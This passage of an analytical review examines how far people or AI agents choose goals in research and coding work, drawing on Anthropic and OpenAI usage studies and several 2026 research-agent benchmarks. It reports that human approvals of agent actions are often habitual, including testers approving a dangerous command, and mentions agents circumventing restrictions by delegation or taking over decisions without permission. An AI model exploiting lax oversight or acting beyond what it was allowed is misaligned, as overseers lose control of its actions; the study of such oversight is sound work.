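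Anthropic also had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap comes from differences in factors such as the kind of task, its value and the model. After adjusting for these, Anthropic finds that each step up in expertise comes with 9% more actions and 13% more output, or about 40% more actions and 60% more output over the four steps from novice to expert.

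Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged from the transcript that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the request, or explicit confirmation from the user. The rates below compare similar kinds of work.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
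|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

A user who gets a correct explanation and closes the window leaves no firm evidence of success, so the low rates of verified success don't mean that most sessions failed. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit. Being a professional programmer made less difference. In sessions that changed code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

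Anthropic interprets these results as evidence that understanding the problem helps people direct an agent. That is plausible, especially given how often experts recovered from trouble, but the method could exaggerate the effect. The classifier rates users as more expert when they ask Claude to run a test, and a passing test also counts as evidence of success. A session that goes badly may contain more corrections from Claude, which would lower the user's expertise rating. Comparing similar tasks doesn't fix this, because the expertise and success ratings come from the same transcript. An independent measure of expertise, such as a skills test taken before the session, would give a better estimate.

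### How long agents run and who interrupts them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat later that month. Because the increase was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out, Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed, as well as better models.

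At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

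The pattern could also arise because experienced users bring harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, or because people who like working this way are more likely to reach 750 sessions. Some users were watching, since they interrupted, but it is unclear whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns without an interruption.

Claude also paused on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify samples of 500,000 pauses and 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason for a pause, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% of pauses were to clarify a vague request, and 12% were to ask for passwords or other access that Claude lacked. Of the interruptions, 32% were to correct Claude or supply missing technical information,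 and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5% were because people changed what they wanted.

People often made planning decisions because Claude asked them to choose, and many of their interruptions supplied facts that Claude didn't have. A person who steps in to say which server a program should use may be no better than Claude at planning or programming. The counts don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments.

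Automatic approval is now the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and a classifier blocks actions it flags as risky, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Before the change, users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. This suggests that people pay closer attention to planning than to execution, although plans may just need changing more often than commands.

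There is also direct evidence that people approved many requests out of habit. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and in each session it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, a logged approval is weak evidence that the person considered the action.

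### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the agent total includes agents working in parallel and agents started by other agents. The figure doesn't measure how much research the agents completed, since an hour spent on a failed approach counts as much as an hour spent solving the problem.

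Use also varies widely within the organisation. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of computing a day, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The 3.1 figure may therefore describe a few people running large groups of agents better than it describes a typical researcher.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's phases of research. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. The agents' technical help appears to have replaced some help from colleagues. Posts in one of the main internal support channels declined, and one team stopped holding its advice sessions.

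However, OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and this measure understates planning. A decision to abandon an experiment may take one sentence, while the code for the experiment takes thousands of lines. Agents could do half of an organisation's planning and still produce very little planning text. Planning's low share of tokens fits OpenAI's statement that people set the research priorities, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

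In the six months before the September account, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. So agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks alone, even if every task eventually succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and an intervention could be anything from stating a small preference to rescuing a failing task, so the figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without help.

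OpenAI published a follow-up in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training). A research manager who knew only the average could easily supervise the training-run checks too closely and the inference coding too little.

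### Why use differs from ability

Agents can finish week-long tasks in METR's tests, but at OpenAI they need help with much shorter ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure this gap by comparing estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. The task lengths estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research.

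Part of that gap probably exists because real projects are harder, since they depend on unwritten knowledge and often lack clear criteria for success. But the ratios shouldn't be used to convert one kind of horizon into the other. Naam estimated the benchmark figures by converting scores on Epoch AI's general index into METR horizons. The companies' internal figures come from tasks that people chose to give to agents, and those people could step in at any time. Someone may redirect an agent to save ten minutes, even if it would have recovered without help.

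Anthropic's February study draws almost the opposite conclusion, arguing that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while only about one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted longer than 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure is human working time and the Claude Code figure is the agent's running time. An agent that works seven times faster than a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes.

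The better evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This shows that people could step in less without getting worse results overall. But the product and the models improved over the same months, so the drop doesn't show that staff had been intervening too much in August. To test that, a company could randomly block human intervention in some low-risk sessions and compare the results. Neither of Anthropic's usage studies did this.

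Another limitation is that AI models did most of the reading, because of privacy rules and the number of sessions. In the June study, separate logs showed code changes in over 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or changing code. This supports its labels for the type of work, but no log records who made a planning decision. Anthropic found that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, though two models can make the same mistakes. In the February study, Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

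The June study also counted only interactive sessions, where a person exchanges messages with Claude. Anthropic says that other use makes up a substantial share of activity. For example, a company might have a program start Claude every night to update its software, with nobody present to make decisions. Including such sessions would probably have lowered people's share of the decisions, so the 70% figure applies only to people working alongside an agent.

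Both companies sell the agents they study, and outsiders can't inspect most of the underlying records. The results are still worth taking seriously, and some are unflattering, such as OpenAI's figures on interventions. But the companies chose what to count and when to publish, so an outside study with access to the same records would be valuable.

Even perfect records would only show what people do under a particular product design. When Claude Code asked for permission by default, some people gave it because they hadn't changed the settings. The new default will reduce the number of human approvals even if neither the models nor the users change. The design also affects who makes planning decisions. An interactive session starts when a person types a request, and by then that person has usually chosen the goal. People will therefore make many of the planning decisions in such sessions, even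 if Claude could have made them well.

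## How well AI systems choose what to work on

Scientific research offers evidence of how well an AI system would choose a goal, which records of interactive sessions and the small share of planning text in agents' output cannot show. Researchers can compare the studies an agent proposes with the ones scientists later did, or run the proposed experiments and judge the results. These tests do not settle whether people should keep the choice even if AI chooses well.

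Choosing what to work on involves several decisions. The retailer's data scientist chooses a field (customers rather than suppliers), a question (why customers come back less often) and an approach (perhaps a survey of people who left). If hardly anyone answers, the data scientist has to decide whether to drop the survey. An AI system could be good at some of these decisions and bad at others, and most experiments leave only some of them to the AI.

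### How one sentence can change the field

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, built a system in which a coding agent writes candidate questions, picks one, carries out the study and writes a paper. A person sets the general area in a sentence or two.

Fujimura developed the system over 13 runs, revising the instructions along the way. In the first run, with no field set, the agent thought of only two questions, chose a classical probability problem and finished in about 12 of the 180 minutes available. The instructions for the next nine runs set the field as computer science. In the last of these, seven of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The agent was working under related limits and had apparently drawn its topics from them.

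Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting research on societal problems with open data. The same model wrote 14 of its 15 questions about societal problems, up from none, and chose to study the monitoring of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in drinking water. Other instructions changed at the same time, including the intended readers, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. But the agent's choice of field clearly depended heavily on what people had written.

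For the evaluation, Fujimura froze the system and reported five runs. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment. No agent could see another's run, yet all five considered the same satellite dataset, AlphaEarth, and four of the five final studies used it. Fujimura attributes this partly to the selection rules, which required a recent technology with public outputs and public data to check them against, and few resources qualify. Besides the sentence about the area, people shaped the choice through about 7,300 words of instructions and a further 2,400 on how to find a question, including how to score candidates and which types of study to avoid.

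The system's research questions were respectable but not exciting. Two AI models not involved in the research read each paper twice and rated the questions 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5 on average. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. Fujimura thinks the system is weakest at finding questions that matter and whose answers aren't already determined by the design.

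### Comparing agents' proposals with researchers' papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' choices with those of whole research communities. Agents built on six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, such as code generation, and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The study compared these with 11,566 papers that researchers in the same areas published between January and August 2026.

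The study measured how closely proposals matched real papers in their citations and ideas. The citation score for two documents is the number of references they share divided by the number that appear in either one. Two documents with 30 references each, ten of them shared, score 10/50, or 20%. The score for a set of proposals combines two averages, one based on the closest paper to each proposal and the other on the closest proposal to each paper. A set therefore scores well only if it both resembles real papers and covers the field.

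To compare ideas, a language model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model judged whether each paper agreed, under each heading, with any of the five proposals most similar to it. Agreement counts for more under headings where it is rare. If p is the share of papers that agree with a similar human paper under a heading, the heading's weight is −log₂ p. A heading where half the papers agree has a weight of 1, and one where a sixteenth agree has a weight of 4.

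Researchers seldom have exactly the same idea, so Zhong and colleagues also scored the 2026 papers against one another to set a human level. The agents averaged 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas, and no group of agents reached half of it on either measure. Part of the gap could arise because a typical group wrote only 300 proposals, fewer than the number of papers. But when Zhong and colleagues enlarged some groups until they had as many proposals as papers, agreement levelled off well below the human level.

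The table shows the share of 2026 papers on machine learning systems that had a match under four of the headings. Each agent in this comparison had an assigned topic.

| Heading | Match with another 2026 paper | Match with Llama 4 Scout's proposals | Match with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
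| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

AI agents choose the same problems and have the same motivations as researchers much more often than they choose the same approaches. For example, some AI models run more slowly because parts of them have to be fetched from slower memory. One 2026 paper retrained the component that selects the parts to reuse recent ones. An agent addressing the same problem proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which parts to fetch. Another agent did arrive at the paper's approach.

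Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents have more difficulty turning a direction into a concrete approach than finding one. This may give agents too much credit for finding directions, because DeepSeek's proposals were already far below the human level on problems, and people supplied much of the breadth by assigning topics. In automated research, the 2026 papers covered 200 kinds of task, while DeepSeek agents that chose freely covered 36. Agents that were assigned topics and could read one another's proposals covered 192, and came close to the researchers' mix of tasks and of methods. But they still reached only about half of the researchers' pairings of task and method, and their ideas matched barely more papers than those of agents that chose freely.

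### Whether agreement with researchers shows good judgment

The 2026 papers show what experts thought was worth months of their time, so agreement with them is some evidence of good judgment. But researchers also follow fashion and funding, and a proposal for valuable work that everyone had neglected would count as a miss. The comparison also favours the papers, because the researchers could respond to events in 2026 and drop failed approaches before publishing, while the agents had to propose an approach without trying it.

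In IdeaTaste, models that matched more human ideas did not always receive higher ratings. Eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 papers without being told which were which. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received 46.9, close to the papers' average of 49.5.

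Zhong and colleagues used the same reviews to check whether proposals without a matching paper were overlooked opportunities. Reviewers scored matched proposals 15 points lower on expected success than the papers they matched, and unmatched proposals 26 points lower than unmatched papers. Yet matched and unmatched proposals received almost the same overall ratings, 39.2 and 37.9. The typical unmatched proposal was therefore not an overlooked opportunity, but the evidence that it was worse than a matched one comes mainly from reviewers' guesses about whether it would work. Reviewers also identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so any prejudice against AI work could have lowered the scores.

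IdeaTaste gives strong evidence that these agents choose differently from researchers, but weaker evidence that they choose worse. All six models are also well behind the best available. The average quality of hundreds of proposals may not matter much to a laboratory that needs only three good ones, as long as somebody can identify them.

### Picking the best of several experiments

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested whether agents can identify their own best ideas, using stronger models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Kanke gave six models seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026, recent enough that few follow-up studies existed. Each model, working once as a single agent and once as a team, proposed five small experiments per paper. It set a threshold for each result to pass, estimated the chance of passing, and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile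 they were. Other agents then attempted every experiment, regardless of rank, and three AI auditors judged the results.

Of the 415 experiments the agents proposed, the auditors and separate AI novelty judges found 194 sound, valuable and new. Reviewing models judged that only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. About two-thirds of the experiments extended the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. Kanke also asked the models to list obvious follow-ups after reading only the paper, and 44% of the experiments appeared on those lists. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same check first, whether they worked alone or as teams.

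The agents were less good at ranking their proposals. Their first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the agent wrote down first worked about as well, with the agent's ranking doing better by three percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write their obvious ideas first and then rank their proposals in roughly the same order. Their first choices passed their thresholds 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their last choices. This suggests that agents prefer experiments likely to come out as expected, which may not be the ones that teach the most.

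Kanke scored the agents' forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments on the other papers passed. However, a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five descriptions did about as well, so the agents' extra reading and searching did not measurably improve their forecasts.

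Passing a threshold was a poor guide to an experiment's worth. Experiments by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for those by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, but the GPT models had set stricter tests. The GPT models also produced two-thirds of the ideas that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper, but the reviewing models recommended larger follow-up studies more often for the two Claude models' experiments. A laboratory might therefore choose a different model depending on whether it wants surprising ideas or dependable next steps.

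Kanke had no human comparison, so it is unknown whether researchers would rank their own ideas better. All the judges were AI models, two of the three auditors were also contestants, and the auditors had seen the outcomes. Every experiment ran regardless of its ranking, and an agent with a limited budget might rank more carefully. For now, companies seem to have people decide what to work on. Kanke cites a METR risk assessment that found no sign of agents deciding research agendas or budgets at any of four leading AI companies.

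### Committing too early and giving up too late

Longer projects test the choices an agent makes after its first one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers to answer. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Because people chose the questions, the agents had to choose only the approach and decide when to drop it. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

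The original authors graded the two resulting papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But they thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents also did all the engineering without help.

The agents gave up promising ideas on weak evidence, then kept working on weak papers despite repeated evidence against them. The agent studying personas had planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests, with 110 hours left. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, and wrote a paper about the negative result. The agents' own AI reviewer never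 accepted a draft in about 15 rounds of revision, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to a lenient outside AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure instead, which may have encouraged the negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. Both models are older than the best ones in rTaste, so current agents may do better.

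One remedy for agents that change course too soon is to make them commit to a plan. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried this in Station, an environment where six agents pursue their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. Each agent must submit a research proposal to a supervising agent and stick to it for a set period. It must also periodically consider whether a human researcher would find its work important.

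Du and Chung gave the agents questions from three conference papers, withheld the findings and turned off internet access. The agents in Station rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average. With the same amount of experiment time, a multi-agent version of Codex rediscovered 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system, rediscovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model. On one question, about whether a game-playing AI forms plans, removing both the commitment rule and the periodic reflection lowered the score from 75.8% to 57.9%. Du and Chung didn't test removing each one separately.

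Even without them, Station did far better on that question than the other systems, which scored between 6% and 19%. Most of its advantage there must have come from something else, perhaps several agents following separate ideas and building on one another's results. The scores may be too high, since the paper on planning came out in 2025 and the models could have learned its findings in training.

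Committing to a direction is useful only if the direction is good, and many of the agents' directions weren't. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that fell outside the paper's findings, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 for dwelling on minor details. On a question about how neural networks represent time, agents often tried to improve the networks' memory scores instead. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, in which researchers study what is easy to investigate instead of what matters. Agents get clear feedback after every experiment when they work on a memory score, but not when they try to explain how the network keeps time.

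### Solving famous problems

AI systems have solved much harder problems than the ones in these tests, but usually after someone had established that the problem was worth solving. A well-known example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the exponential time hypothesis as the claim that such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with "no human input", and that researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

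Nobody told the model how to proceed, so the result is strong evidence that it can choose an approach, but hardly any evidence that it can choose a problem. In August, a public list of open problems included an entry called *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, with a note that an algorithm this fast would refute the hypothesis. OpenAI announced a similar result at about the same time as Anthropic. The two companies' models probably worked on 3-SAT at about the same time because the problem was famous, whether people or the models chose it.

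In other cases people clearly chose the target, and sometimes told the AI to keep trying after it had failed. Anthropic describes how a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. The staff member told it to try again, and over the next day and a half Claude coordinated about 60 other agents in a much deeper search. The work produced a new lower bound related to the problem, but not a proof.

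Anthropic's researchers pushed Claude to attempt hard problems when they used it to look for weaknesses in cryptography. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes their prompts, in which one researcher complains that the models assume a problem is impossible and so don't try. Another prompt reads "no we don't want to change the targets". These messages contained no cryptographic techniques, but without them Claude might have settled for an easier target or stopped. People also chose the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, for OpenAI's agents. Willison quotes the company as saying that it began the work after hearing a rumour, which turned out to be about work by two mathematicians. The agents resolved the problem about 88 hours after the first of them started.

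A biological discovery announced in September is harder to classify, because people disagree about who directed it. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers prompted about 950 agents to search a huge DNA database. One agent noticed an unusual pattern of repeats by eye, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). The pattern led to an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used method of gene editing. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the discovery to Claude, working "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

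Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, doubts this. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Hunt reports that Mestre considers the result essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggests. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them.

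Even by Anthropic's account, people chose the field, since the company had set up a group to search DNA data for unknown families of proteins. The dispute is about who chose which of the many patterns in the data to investigate. If Anthropic is right, an agent did, and the case is better evidence than the 3-SAT result that an agent can choose a question. If Mestre is right, people had already narrowed the search to the kind of pattern the agent then found. The researchers' prompts and the agents' full logs would help settle who is right, but not whether the pattern was a good choice. That depends largely on what the enzymes do, which nobody knew when Anthropic announced the discovery.

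## Reasons for leaving goals to people

Even if agents prove to be good at choosing questions, people may still have reasons to choose for themselves. Those who want people to keep choosing goals give four reasons: people choose better, only people know what they want, people have the right to decide because they live with the results, and the purpose of some work is for people to understand something. Better AI would weaken some of these reasons much more than others.

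### Final goals and sub-goals

A final goal is an outcome somebody wants for its own sake, at least as far as the job is concerned. A sub-goal is an outcome somebody pursues because it helps reach another goal. No agent could do a long job without setting sub-goals. Cursor's planning agents, for example, had to decide which part of the browser to build next, because the instruction to build a browser didn't list the steps. Requiring people to choose every goal would therefore rule out agents, so the serious arguments are about final goals.

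The line between the two is hard to draw in the retailer's study, because it moves with the breadth of the instruction.

| Instruction to the agent | What the person decides | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survey customers who haven't ordered for six months | The question, the method and who counts as a lost customer | How to word the survey |
| Find out why customers come back less often | The question | The method, and what "less often" means |
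| Get more customers to come back | The result | Whether to study the problem at all, and which remedy to propose |

Under the broadest instruction, the study is only a sub-goal, so the agent might skip it and propose discounts. These could bring customers back but lose the retailer money on every order. The agent would then have met the stated goal but not the one behind it, since the retailer presumably wants returning customers for the profit they bring.

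A rough test for whether the agent should ask about a sub-goal is whether the person would care which one it picked if they knew the alternatives. The retailer probably doesn't care whether the agent cleans the data by region or by year, but it does care whether the agent studies lost customers or smaller orders. The test can fail because the agent has to predict what the retailer would care about, and if it predicts wrongly, it won't know that it should have asked.

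OpenAI faced the same problem at a much larger scale when it wrote the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue it autonomously. A model that did could treat every user's request as a sub-goal, and carry it out only if it judged the result good for humanity. The October 2026 version of the Model Spec also limits the sub-goals a model may set. It bars GPT from getting around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

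### Whether people choose better

In the tests of research judgment, agents often proposed predictable experiments and dropped promising ideas too early, which gives some support to the argument from skill. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, offer an explanation that applies beyond research. When experts make high-stakes, one-off choices with no single clear right answer, they draw on knowledge of the situation, unwritten know-how and ethical intuition that AI models lack. For instance, the retailer's manager may remember that customers began to drift away after a popular employee left, a fact that no database records.

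This argument holds only while people choose goals better than AI does. Anyone who relies on skill alone has to accept handing over the goals once that changes. Autor and Manyika acknowledged that AI was improving at expert decisions every year and that even the best experts are inconsistent. They still expected full automation to stay out of reach for most of the following decade, but they made that forecast before agents could finish a week's work on software.

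Giving a person the last word doesn't guarantee a better choice. Autor and Manyika describe a 2024 study of radiologists who used CheXpert, a diagnostic AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of them. Access to its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. They often overruled its confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones. A manager who picks from an agent's list of proposals could easily make the same mistakes.

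Human skill could also matter after AI becomes better at choosing goals, because people lose abilities they don't use. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little recent experience of flying by hand stalled an aircraft that could still fly. A manager who hasn't chosen a project for years might similarly be slow to notice that an agent has chosen badly. But this is a reason for managers to practice regularly, perhaps on one project in ten, rather than choose every project. Unlike the pilots, managers also usually have days to think.

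### Whether an agent can find out what people want

An agent could be an excellent judge of research and still not know why this retailer cares about returning customers. It can't work out from general intelligence alone whether the owner wants higher profits this year or is preparing to sell the business and needs a loyal customer base to show buyers.

An agent that doesn't know what people want can ask them, or infer it from what it has already seen. OpenAI has added guidance on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An Anthropic course for teams of people and agents teaches that humans always set the team's "north star", or main objective, and that a person should make every decision that needs judgment. In one exercise, though, users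 describe their project and the agent guesses the north star in a sentence for them to correct. Correcting a draft is quicker than writing one, but a plausible draft may also lead a team to accept an objective it would not have written itself.

Asking works less well when people haven't made up their minds. The retailer may never have considered how much profit it would give up for loyalty until an agent presents two plans. Its preference will then depend partly on how the agent describes them.

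OpenAI's Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, says that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its users didn't foresee, but one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, for example, GPT can say so and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of the user's eventual view "as a decision the user has already made".

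In the email example, OpenAI would still want the user to decide whether to send the message even if GPT could predict the regret perfectly. That position needs a justification based on who is entitled to choose, rather than on missing information. It is only an aim so far. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

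### Who has the right to decide

One argument for leaving goals to people is that those who live with the consequences should choose, however clever their adviser is. A patient, for example, decides whether to have an operation even though the surgeon knows more about it. OpenAI takes roughly this position, within limits that it sets itself. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it says it wants models to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Developers direct their own applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. OpenAI says that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

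One difficulty is that the people who choose the goal are often not the people who live with the results. The retailer's managers could choose to study how to make accounts harder to close, which would affect customers who have no say. The argument gives those customers a claim too, and an impartial AI system might look after their interests better than the managers would. Similarly, OpenAI's users didn't choose the boundaries.

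A harder objection is that leaving the choice to people can lead to more deaths. Suppose a hospital's AI system would reliably choose research that saves more patients than the research the hospital's committee prefers. If the committee chooses instead, some patients die who could have been saved. The best reply is that a right to decide includes a right to delegate. The hospital and its patients could agree to let the system choose, provided they know what they are handing over and can take it back. The argument rules out an agent that takes over the decision without permission or resists giving it back. Similarly, a section of the new Model Spec tells GPT to support correction and shutdown, and to flag its disagreements openly.

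Another reason to keep a named person involved is accountability. If a project harms someone, a court can order a company to pay and a board can dismiss a manager, but nobody can make an agent compensate the victims. A person doesn't strictly have to choose the goal for victims to be compensated, because a company could accept liability for its agent's choices, as it does for its machinery. But a manager who never understood the goal would have little chance of preventing the harm.

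### When human understanding is the purpose

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies that use famous problems as benchmarks can produce the answer without the rest of this process. The medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false results could "destroy fertile ground", and they see the same threat in other professions where training also teaches people to ask new questions.

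Most of the declaration is about solving problems, but it is also relevant to choosing them. The medallists often suggest a problem to a student mainly to develop the student's skills, whereas a company looking for a benchmark wants a famous, hard problem.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) gives an example of what people can learn from attempting a problem. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns sums of powers. Gowers wrote down the cubes, repeatedly took the differences between neighbouring numbers, and found that the differences eventually become constant, at 6 for cubes. Gowers didn't find a proof, but when the topic came up at school years later, Gowers understood it much better for having discovered it alone.

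Gowers nevertheless refused to sign. In his view, some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while for others solving problems is a means to understanding. He didn't want to tell the first group that their temperament was wrong.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two further objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards of understanding change. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully understand, and mathematicians routinely build on theorems they haven't digested. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out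 that universities have long rewarded the number of papers instead. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes remedying this by giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had.

Understanding may still matter despite these objections. A bigger gap in the argument for leaving goals to people is that they can learn from problems someone else picked. An AI system could choose problems for mathematicians the way a good tutor chooses exercises for a student. People would have to choose some problems themselves to learn how to ask questions, but not all of them. The argument also covers only some kinds of work. If the retailer's customers come back, the owner may not care whether anyone there understands why.

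### If AI chose as well as people

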